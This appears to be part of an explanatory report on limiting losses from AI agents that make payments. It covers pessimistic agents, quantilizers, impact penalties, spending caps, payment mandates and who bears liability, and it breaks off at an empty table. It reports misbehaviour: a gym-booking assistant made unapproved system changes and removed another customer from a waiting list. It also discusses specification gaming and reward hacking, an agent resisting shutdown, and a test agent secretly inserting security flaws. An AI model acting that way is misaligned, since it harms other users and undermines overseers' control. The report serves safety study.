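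CVaR is most useful when losses are too large to average out. In the earlier example, an agent saves £120,000 a month but could lose £50 million. The expected value is positive, but the average loss in the worst 1% of months is about £4.9 million.

However, CVaR only accounts for chance. The calculation uses the 0.1% fraud rate as given, so it doesn't help a company whose estimate of that rate is wrong.

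### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tackle the problem of not knowing the right model. They define an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a program already known to be safe. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. It gives each a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.
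2. It sorts the models by weight and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a share β of the total.
3. For each policy (a complete plan for how to act), it works out the expected reward *V* under every model it kept, and notes the lowest figure. It then chooses the policy whose lowest figure is highest: argmax over policies π of the minimum over models ν of *V*(π, ν).
4. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If that beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if its own figure is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

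Suppose the payments agent has two models of fraud, one with a rate of 0.1% and a weight of 98%, and the other with a rate of 5% and a weight of 2%. If β is 95%, the agent keeps only the first model and pays. If β is 99%, it keeps both models and asks, because paying could cost £200.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. With a probability of at least

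1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

the agent will never be the first to cause such an event, unless the mentor chooses the action. Here *w* is the weight the agent originally gave to the true model, and *c* is a constant that depends on the event.

For any event, such as emptying the company's account, the proof uses a second model that matches the true one except that all rewards stop forever once the event happens. The two models make the same predictions until then, so no evidence from before the event can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the agent's set, and under that model any action that causes the event has zero value. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. This works even if nobody has described the event in advance or recognised it as bad.

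The guarantee requires the agent to take seriously a huge number of very unlikely models, though. If the true model starts with a weight of 1% and the imagined model has a thousandth of that, β has to be 99.99999% to get a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could make all the decisions for a while first, which would give the true model much more weight. They also cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute the agent's decisions unless its set of models is very simple.

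A more basic objection is that the worst case depends on which models the designer includes. If the set includes a model in which half of all invoices with changed bank details are fraudulent, the agent will ask about any such invoice over £20. If it leaves out the 5% model, the agent will pay the £4,000. The theorem assumes the true model is in the set. Cohen and Hutter can meet this assumption by including every computable model, but a company choosing a handful of fraud rates can't.

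### Blocking actions that might cause harm

A company may prefer to check an existing agent's actions rather than build a pessimistic agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that estimates an upper bound on the chance of harm from each action and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

One way to choose a cautious action is like consulting a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence, when one of them is right but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss the danger if the correct expert is outvoted. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct expert's, so it is a safe upper bound.

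In practice, some theories fit the evidence better than others. A theory counts as credible if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the original weight of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

chance of harm under the true theory ≤ highest chance of harm under any credible theory,

and this holds for every action at every time. The observations don't have to be independent of each other. In the invoice example, the 5% model has a weight of 2%, so it counts as credible when α is 1% but not when α is 5%. With a limit of 0.25%, the check blocks the payment in the first case and allows it in the second.

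The researchers tested the check on a simulated game that imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An agent picks one of ten options, up to 25 times, and an option that pays too much explodes and ends the game. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a very small α, the check blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and earnings were low. With an α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler check that averaged the theories by weight, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment is small, and it gives a company no strong reason to prefer the more complicated check to a well-calculated average.

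Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since some theories that fit all the data will still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to rule out such theories. The agent proposing the actions may also learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

Marín and Chaudhary propose a similar rule for business agents. It allows an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an upper estimate of the unobserved risk by a safety margin. That risk has three parts: drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and series of actions that are harmful only in combination. They describe the rule as a design principle, not a theorem. To apply it, a company would have to measure capacity and risk on a common scale.

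### How many questions the agent has to ask

Deferring to a person works only if that person has time to answer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how few questions an agent can ask and still avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm.

Most theories of learning add up the results of each decision, so later successes can make up for an early mistake. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply together each decision's chance of avoiding catastrophe, which gives the probability of avoiding it every time.

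Their first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking about a fixed share of cases or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor could always avoid one. For example, an agent might face a very large number of types of invoice, where knowing how to handle one type doesn't help with the others. If it asks less and less often, it will keep meeting types it has never asked about and will have to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong.

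The agent can do better if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn from examples and similar cases call for similar actions. Formally, the second assumption is that using the mentor's action from case *x*′ in case *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two cases, where *L* is a constant. The agent follows the policies that have best matched the mentor so far. It asks the mentor when a case is too far from every past case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering, and occasionally at random. Over time, the share of cases in which it asks and its shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero.

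They may approach zero very slowly. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the guarantee allows about *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2) questions in *T* cases, where *n* is the number of measurements that describe each case. In a million cases, the agent might ask about 10% of the time with one measurement and 72% with ten. These are upper limits, so an actual agent may need fewer questions.

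Fraud can also violate the second assumption. Plaut and colleagues assume only that there is some way of describing cases so that similar cases call for similar actions, and the agent doesn't have to know what it is. But a thief can copy a genuine invoice in every detail except the account number, and if nothing in the agent's data distinguishes the two invoices, no such description exists.

The mentor can also be wrong, and these guarantees only ensure results nearly as good as the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application without one. This is reasonable for surgery, but many companies will find that their clerks are only decent at spotting fraud.

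In both theories, the agent asks the mentor to decide what to do, not just to approve its proposal. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions even if they would never have carried it out themselves. The clerk should therefore phone the supplier and decide how to handle the invoice, instead of just clicking "approve".

### The gym waiting list

So far, the agent has had the right goal and only lacked information. An incident in Australia had a different cause. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) cited an ABC News report of 10 August about an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system so it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this.

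The problem arose because the request to book a class left out some things the user cared about, such as not harming other customers. Knowing more about the booking system wouldn't have helped, since removing a rival is an effective way to get a place. ASD calls this kind of failure specification gaming, which means achieving an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

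An agent told to ask whenever an action seems risky might not have asked in this case, because it might have rated the removal as certain to work and harmless. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that limit the damage when the agent's way of scoring actions is wrong.

### Staying close to what people ordinarily do

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution, a list of possible actions with the probability that an ordinary person would take each. The agent ranks the actions by its own score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. A *q* of 1 gives pure imitation. As *q* approaches zero, the agent comes close to always picking the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

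No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for a person. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour, even if the agent's score ignores that harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions (*q* = 0.1) and so does at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. If one person in 10,000 would remove a rival from a gym's waiting list, this agent would do it at most one time in 1,000.

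For the invoice, suppose clerks phone the supplier 90% of the time, wait 8% of the time and pay at once 2% of the time. The agent assumes the fraud rate is 0.1%, so it ranks paying at once first, phoning second and waiting last. With *q* at 10%, the top tenth consists of the 2% of cases in which clerks pay at once and another 8% in which they phone, so the agent pays at once one time in five. The results below assume a true fraud rate of 5%.

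| Who decides | Chance of paying unchecked | Expected fraud loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 2% | £4 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 10% | 20% | £40 |
| Agent that always picks the top-scoring action | 100% | £200 |

The quantilizer's loss is exactly ten times the clerks' loss, which is the most the limit allows. The limit holds, but it gives little protection if the clerks' loss is already high.

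Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proofs and sets out when they apply. If the score can overstate an action's value but can't understate it by more than a fixed amount, no strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilization for the same maximum increase in any action's probability. *When to use quantilization*, a shorter summary of the same proofs, gives the reason: any strategy that puts much more weight on some action can be defeated by a cost that falls entirely on that action. If the score can understate value without limit, the quantilizer loses its advantage, because it can keep the hidden costs of people's ordinary behaviour while losing hidden benefits that may have been offsetting them.

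Carey also tested the idea on three simple games, using up to 3,835 human demonstrations per game. In every game, an agent trained to maximise a flawed score exploited the flaw, and the quantilizers did better. But imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two games, including video pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. Quantilizers were clearly worth the extra complication only in the third game.

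Repeated decisions are a more serious problem. Suppose ten payments are harmless separately but would together empty an account, and a clerk would make each with a probability of 10%. If the choices are independent, the chance that the clerk makes all ten is one in ten billion. A quantilizer that applies a *q* of 10% to each payment can raise each probability to 100%, so it could be certain to empty the account. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives a reasonably efficient algorithm, but it assumes that harms at different steps are independent, so it doesn't cover actions that are harmful only in combination.

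Language models already use something similar. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and a scoring model picks the best. This makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as it was in a single try, so *n* has the same role as 1/*q*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, selecting more strongly on a flawed score first improves the true result and then makes it worse. It proposes hedging by tuning how strongly the score influences the choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to the same problem without retraining the scoring model. Neither paper tests an agent that can move money, but a company that has its agent draft 50 plans and run the top-scoring one should take the risk seriously.

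### Penalising changes to what remains possible

Another approach is to discourage large side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, score an action *a* in situation *s* as

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / scale.

*R* is the reward for the task, *Q*ᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal *i* from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent loses reward for changing what it could still achieve. The scale keeps this penalty comparable across situations, and λ sets its weight.

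Removing a customer from a waiting list makes it harder to get that customer into the class, so the penalty rises if getting them in is one of the other goals. Suppose the removal has a reward of 1 and a scaled penalty of 0.4, which is multiplied by λ, while joining the end of the list has a reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The agent removes the customer if λ is below 1.25 and joins the end of the list if it is above.

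The designer doesn't have to think of every goal that matters. In small grid puzzles, Turner and colleagues used randomly generated goals, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner from which the agent couldn't retrieve it. The penalty also covers increases in what the agent can achieve, because otherwise the agent could gain by preventing people from switching it off.

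Too large a penalty makes the agent useless. In these puzzles, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the game and made every other goal unreachable. The method is also less suited to some problems, such as checking who is being paid. Paying £4,000 to a thief uses up as much money as paying the real supplier, so both incur the same penalty for side effects.

Comparing every action with doing nothing assumes that doing nothing is acceptable, which may not be true if a family is waiting for a benefit payment or a machine has no safe way to stop. The comparison also starts afresh at each step, so if the gym agent had removed the customer by mistake and could have put them back, it would have received another penalty for doing so. Turner and colleagues chose this design because the obvious alternative, comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted,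 is worse. Under that rule, an agent might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed.

### Adjusting caution after each loss

Somebody still has to choose λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically and apply the method to agents built on language models. They replace the *Q* values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default, such as deferring. After each step, the software sets

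new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the company will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η at 0.1 and α at 5%, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean steps to undo the effect of one loss.

The average loss after *T* steps is then at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / *T*,

where λ₀ is the starting level and λ̄ is the level at which the agent always chooses the safe default. This holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an attacker. It requires that the safe default causes no loss, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that the software sees each loss.

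In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure with moral choices while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps. A violation counted only if the agent could have avoided it.

| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
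| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The agent with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the unrestricted one, with roughly 40% fewer violations. The agent with a 5% target gave up much more reward. The rates also stayed near their targets in a second test, in which weaker models reviewed the work of a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to insert security flaws.

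This is better evidence than most of these rules have, because it comes from fairly recent language models. But the guarantee takes time to become useful. If λ̄ is 1 and λ₀ is 0, a 5% target guarantees an average loss of no more than 16% after 100 steps, and 5.1% after 10,000. Delays in discovering losses weaken the guarantee. If a misdirected payment takes six weeks to discover, about 300 more invoices with changed bank details arrive in the meantime, which adds 12 percentage points to the bound after a year, or 2,500 such invoices.

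Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after a loss, so the company must be able to withstand the first one. Because λ falls during quiet periods, a patient fraudster can also wait until the agent is less cautious.

### What a company can use now

The idealised agents are out of reach, but a company can put several of their ideas into a short program that runs before every payment:

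1. **If the payment would be the first to that account, pass it to a clerk.** This borrows the principle of leaving unprecedented actions to the mentor, and applies however confident the agent is.
2. **Otherwise, multiply the amount by the highest failure rate that the company's records can't rule out for that kind of invoice.** If the result is more than £10, ask. The staged plan requires 12,000 clean medium payments, which puts the rate below 0.025%. A £5,000 invoice from a known account then carries an expected loss of at most £1.25, so the agent can pay it without asking.
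3. **If nobody can answer in time, compare that expected loss with the cost of waiting.** For the £4,000 invoice, the agent should give up the £80 discount to avoid a possible expected loss of £200. The cost of waiting has to include harm to others, which can grow if many companies' agents hold payments at once.
4. **Restrict the agent to kinds of action that clerks have taken before.** This keeps the most useful part of the quantilizer and avoids its random choices, which would be hard to explain to an auditor.

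The failure rates have to come from the company's records, because a fraudster can influence the agent's own estimate through the wording of an email. Cheng and colleagues suggest combining fixed rules with a language model that judges ambiguous cases. For payments, the model should be able to add questions but not remove any that the rules require.

Automatic adjustment makes sense for small, frequent losses that staff discover quickly, such as mistaken £40 refunds, but not for changed bank details. After about 1,200 checks without a fraud, or six months' work, the highest plausible fraud rate would fall to 0.25%, and the expected loss on a £4,000 invoice would no longer justify asking. But a clerk would have been phoning every supplier during those six months. If the company then stopped the calls, fraudsters would have more reason to try, and the old rate would no longer apply.

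## Limiting how much money an agent can lose

The program that checks an agent's payments can itself be faulty, so a company also needs to limit what it loses when its other safeguards fail. Such losses can grow quickly, as they have with conventional software. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

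### What went wrong at Knight Capital

*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement between Knight and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the sequence of events. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

1. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges, and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
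2. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on.
3. The old function split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the large one. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that told it when to stop, and had not tested it again.
4. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending small orders without stopping. They resulted in more than 4 million trades.

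Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to fail in the same way.

Several ordinary controls were missing. No software compared the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but going over it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

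### What the market access rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies to any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange, including orders from customers who use the broker's connection. The broker's controls must be reasonably designed to stop an order before it reaches the market if

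- it would take the customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is out of bounds, either alone or together with other recent orders;
- it looks like a duplicate;
- it would break a regulation that applies before the order is sent.

The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the loss, although its wording was defective. According to the SEC, the firm's review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. After an earlier error cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight had responded mainly by preventing that exact problem from recurring.

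All of this applies to the payments agent too. For example, a program can compare outgoing payments with incoming invoices, and stop everything if 212 invoices have produced 213 payments. Each payment should also carry a reference number that stays the same when the agent retries after a dropped connection, so the bank can recognise and refuse the duplicate.

### Hard limits on payments

No single limit covers every kind of loss, as the table shows.

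| Limit | Example for the payments agent | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | £5,000 | Many smaller payments |
| Cap on the hourly total | £200,000 | A fault or theft at an ordinary pace |
| Cap on each payee | £20,000 a week to any one account | Payments spread over several accounts |
| Approved payees | The bank pays only accounts on a list that the agent can't edit | A false invoice from an approved supplier |
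| Credentials that expire | The agent's access key works for 15 minutes | Whatever a thief can do in 15 minutes |
| Delay for new payees | The first payment to a new account waits 24 hours | A fraud that nobody looks for during the delay |
| Second authorisation | A manager approves the payment on a separate device | A fraud that also fools the manager |
| Simulation before signing | Software works out which balances would change and compares them with the invoice | Changes between the simulation and the payment |

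Simulation is most useful on a blockchain, where a wallet authorises a transaction by signing it with a secret key. The transaction may run a program whose effects aren't obvious from the request, so the wallet's software tries the transaction on a copy of the ledger before signing. A simulation would have shown Lobstar Wilde's whole holding leaving its wallet, but software would still have had to compare that result with the request and refuse to sign.

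The bank should enforce the limits if it can, because then they hold even if an attacker takes over the company's servers. If the bank doesn't offer an hourly cap, the company can keep the agent's account nearly empty, with no overdraft, and have a separate system top it up every hour.

The company also has to control who can raise a limit. A stranger could lift the Grok-linked wallet's standard transfer limits by sending it a gift. Raising a limit should require a person using a system that the agent can't reach. A delay before the increase takes effect would give others time to object, but a decrease can take effect immediately.

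An instruction in the agent's prompt such as "never pay more than £200,000 an hour" isn't a hard limit, because the model may not follow it. Even a model that always followed it would need access to the running total. If the company runs ten copies of the agent at once and none has access to records of the others' payments, together they could pay £2 million in an hour while each one followed its instructions.

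### How much the payments agent could lose

The agent normally pays about £150,000 an hour, so a cap of £200,000 an hour leaves some room for busy periods. If a fault makes it send money to the wrong accounts as fast as the cap allows, and staff need three hours to notice and stop it, the loss can reach £600,000.

This assumes that the software adds up the last 60 minutes of payments before each new one. Many simpler systems reset the total at the start of each clock hour. If the fault begins at 9:59, the agent can use up the nine o'clock allowance in one minute and then the full allowances for ten, eleven and twelve o'clock, paying out £800,000 by 12:59.

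In general, if *C* is the hourly cap and *T* the time to stop the fault, rounded up to whole hours, the largest loss is

*C* × *T* with a rolling cap, and *C* × (*T* + 1) with a clock-hour cap.

A fault that begins at five in the afternoon and lasts until nine the next morning could therefore cost £3.2 million even with a rolling cap. Since the agent does not need to pay suppliers at night, its cap outside working hours should be zero.

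The hourly cap doesn't limit losses from a fault that leaves the agent paying at its normal rate. If the agent misdirects every payment at that rate, it loses £450,000 in three hours without reaching the cap. Lowering the cap to £150,000 wouldn't reduce that loss, and it would block legitimate payments in every busy hour. Stopping the fault after one hour instead of three would cut the loss to £150,000.

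The cap can be much tighter where legitimate payments are small. About ten invoices a day come with new bank details, and at £600 each they total £6,000, so the company can cap all payments to new payees at £10,000 a day without much disruption. A theft that needs a new payee then costs at most £10,000, or £20,000 if the thief uses one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. The staged plan already requires a person to confirm these payees, but the cap limits the loss if someone fools that person or a fault skips the check.

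The cap works only if the software defines "new" carefully. It should go by the account number, because a thief will use the name of a familiar supplier. An account should also stay new until someone has confirmed it by calling a phone number already on file. If one successful payment were enough, a thief could send an invoice for £1 and then one for £5,000.

A thief can also take £10,000 every working day until somebody notices. If a misdirected payment takes six weeks to discover, that adds up to £300,000 over 30 working days. A monthly cap would help, and so would a 24-hour delay if somebody checks the payments during it. Neither the new-payee cap nor the delay affects a supplier already on the list who bills for work that nobody did.

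### Proving what a customer authorised

Spending caps limit the size of a loss, but they don't show whether anyone wanted a particular payment. That is harder to tell when a person's agent buys from an unfamiliar shop, because the shop and the bank never see the person's instructions. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this problem, and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for proving identity online.

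AP2 relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but which others can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed permission a mandate. If a customer wants an agent to buy some shoes once the price drops below $100, the process is:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate listing the acceptable shoes, the permitted shops and the budget.
2. A trusted screen, run by conventional software with no language model behind it, shows the draft to the customer, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandate names the agent's own key and should expire as soon as practical.
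3. When the agent finds the shoes, the shop signs the final basket, including the price.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact basket.
5. Conventional software at the shop and at the service that supplies the card details checks the signatures and conditions, and refuses the purchase if anything fails to match.

If the customer is present at the end, they approve the final basket themselves. The shop can also require this approval if it isn't sure it can meet the customer's conditions. The customer's permission lasts one hour in the sample mandate from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

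The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol attaches a signed statement of identity to an agent's web requests. AP2 doesn't establish who the agent is, so the two can work together, according to *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a guide from the payments company Eco. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token, a substitute card number that the customer can restrict.

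A list of permitted shops would have blocked the $3 payment that the fake programming site requested from agents. If suppliers signed their invoices the way AP2's shops sign baskets, a company could also reject forged invoices automatically.

### What the signatures leave unproved

A valid mandate shows that its conditions were signed with a particular key and that the purchase met them, but those conditions may not be what the customer meant. The agent drafts them, so if it misunderstands a request for concert tickets and puts in the wrong date, a customer in a hurry may sign without noticing the error.

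An agent might also use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids an agent to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this rule relies on the agent to follow it, and the AP2 specification itself treats an agent as a potential attacker. A faulty agent might buy the shoes twice unless the service that supplies the card details also keeps track of used mandates.

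The specification doesn't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. Gong describes how a delegated task can run through a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and further agents, so checking the original permission isn't enough. Someone also has to confirm that every step that mattered financially stayed within that permission.

AP2 also leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. The mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party saw, and the AP2 documentation expresses hope that payment networks will use them to decide who is liable. It still lists the customer, the agent's developer, the shop and the payment companies as parties that could be liable.

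### Agents in customers' bank accounts

Many agents don't use any such scheme. In a speech on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent that tries to act in their account, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports. He also said agents could speed up bank runs. Major banks have reported attempts by agents to act in customers' accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), but Barr didn't say how many accounts were affected, so nobody outside the banks can tell how common the problem is.

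An Axios reporter said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that customers have often given an agent their username and password. Unlike a mandate, a password has no budget, list of payees or expiry date. The bank may see only a normal login. Even if it recognises the agent, it can't tell whether the customer asked for a transfer or just a summary of last month's spending.

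In October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside agents may not move customers' money, although authorised services can still read balances. Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse agent dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

The banks have a good security argument, but they also have money at stake. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that American banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A ban also protects the banks from this. A narrower rule could let agents move money between a customer's own accounts, where a thief gains little, and require the customer's approval for anything else.

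### Getting the money back

How much of a loss a company can recover depends heavily on how the agent paid.

| Method | How recovery works | When it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank takes the money back through the card network (a chargeback), usually within about 120 days | The shop shows that the customer authorised the purchase and received it |
| Bank transfer | The sender's bank asks the recipient's bank to return whatever is left | The thief has already moved the money on |
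| Blockchain | Nobody can cancel a confirmed transfer, so the owner needs the recipient to return the money or a company to freeze it | The recipient is anonymous and no company controls the coins |

Honest recipients usually return a mistaken payment however it was sent, so the differences between payment methods matter most for theft. A fast bank transfer can reach the thief within seconds, which leaves little time to recall it.

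A signed mandate can make it harder for a customer to win a chargeback. If an agent buys the wrong shoes but stays within the mandate's conditions, the shop can use the mandate as evidence that the customer agreed to the purchase. The customer may have been better off without that evidence. This is fair to the shop, which followed the mandate, but it means customers should read a mandate as carefully as a contract.

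It makes sense for the payments agent to pay small, unfamiliar sellers by card and known suppliers by bank transfer. Sellers with large invoices will often refuse cards because they pay a fee on card payments, so the company should confirm their bank details before it sends money.

### Who bears the loss

In the United States, the federal rule Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer whose card or password has been stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and usually at most $500 if they take longer but report the transfers within 60 days of the statement. But the rule generally treats a transfer as authorised if the customer gave someone access to the account and hasn't told the bank to end that access. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas,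 2026) argues that sharing a password with an agent therefore moves the liability to the customer.

This argument is strongest when the agent makes a mistake and weaker when a thief hijacks the agent, since the customer never gave the thief access. According to the Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even after a hack. However, federal law doesn't let a contract waive a consumer's rights under these rules, so the terms can't settle the question. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect it to reach the courts. California is already examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

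Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Under the commercial code that American states have adopted, a business generally bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. An agent that uses the company's real credentials will usually pass that procedure, even if someone has tricked it into making the transfer.

Customers of online brokers carry most of the risk as well. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the terms of five platforms that offer trading agents, and all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The US insurance scheme for brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not an agent's bad trade in an account at a solvent broker. Robinhood makes customers put the agent's money in a separate account, which works much like a hard limit. Its support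 staff can also compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did.

FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, warns in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority. It suggests that firms restrict what agents can do, track their actions and decide where a person should be involved. This guidance is for firms that use agents, and it doesn't require brokers to refund a customer whose own agent makes a mistake.

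**In the United Kingdom**, banks must normally refund unauthorised payments, and customers lose at most £35 unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer themselves, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The reimbursement requirement covers domestic payments by consumers, very small businesses and small charities. The rules were written for people who are deceived, and it isn't clear how they apply when a thief deceives only the agent.

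The invented company is too large for this reimbursement scheme, and larger businesses can also agree to give up some of the protection against unauthorised payments. If the company's agent enters the wrong account number, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but doesn't have to refund it.

**In the European Union**, the rules on unauthorised payments are similar, and the customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new regulation that would require a refund when a fraudster poses as the customer's bank, and would make payment companies liable if they lack adequate fraud controls. That refund wouldn't cover the fraud the payments agent is most likely to face, an invoice from a fake supplier, because it doesn't involve anyone posing as the bank.

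Extending reimbursement to every mistake an agent makes would give banks good reason to block all agents. But if customers bear every loss, developers and banks have less reason to prevent mistakes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a panel at a banking conference in November, which discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bank of America is keeping its restrictions while it works out with agent providers who should be liable.

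Signed limits would allow losses to be divided more sensibly. The bank could pay if it let through a payment outside the limits, the developer if a defect in the agent caused the loss, and the customer if the agent bought something the customer had approved and later regretted. Proving a defect would still be hard, and a small developer might not be able to pay. Until such a rule exists, the company should expect to bear its agent's losses itself. If it can't afford to lose £600,000 in a morning, its hourly cap is too high or its staff are too slow to notice a fault.

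## Keeping physical infrastructure safe when the agent is wrong

Spending limits work because refusing a payment rarely causes immediate harm, but refusing a command to a pump or a power supply can be as dangerous as carrying it out. Equipment also responds slowly, so water may keep flowing for minutes while a large valve closes. The agent's information is less exact than a bank balance, since a level gauge may be off by 10 cm or stuck on yesterday's reading. An error can also injure or kill people, which a refund can't undo.

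### Choosing a fallback state

The payments agent can fall back on leaving invoices unpaid in a queue, but many physical systems need a more active fallback. On an electricity grid, for example, supply has to match demand from second to second. If an agent is discharging a large battery into the grid and stops, other sources have to cover the shortage almost at once. In each case below, something else has to be ready to take over from the agent.

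| The agent's job | What can happen if it just stops | A better fallback state | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
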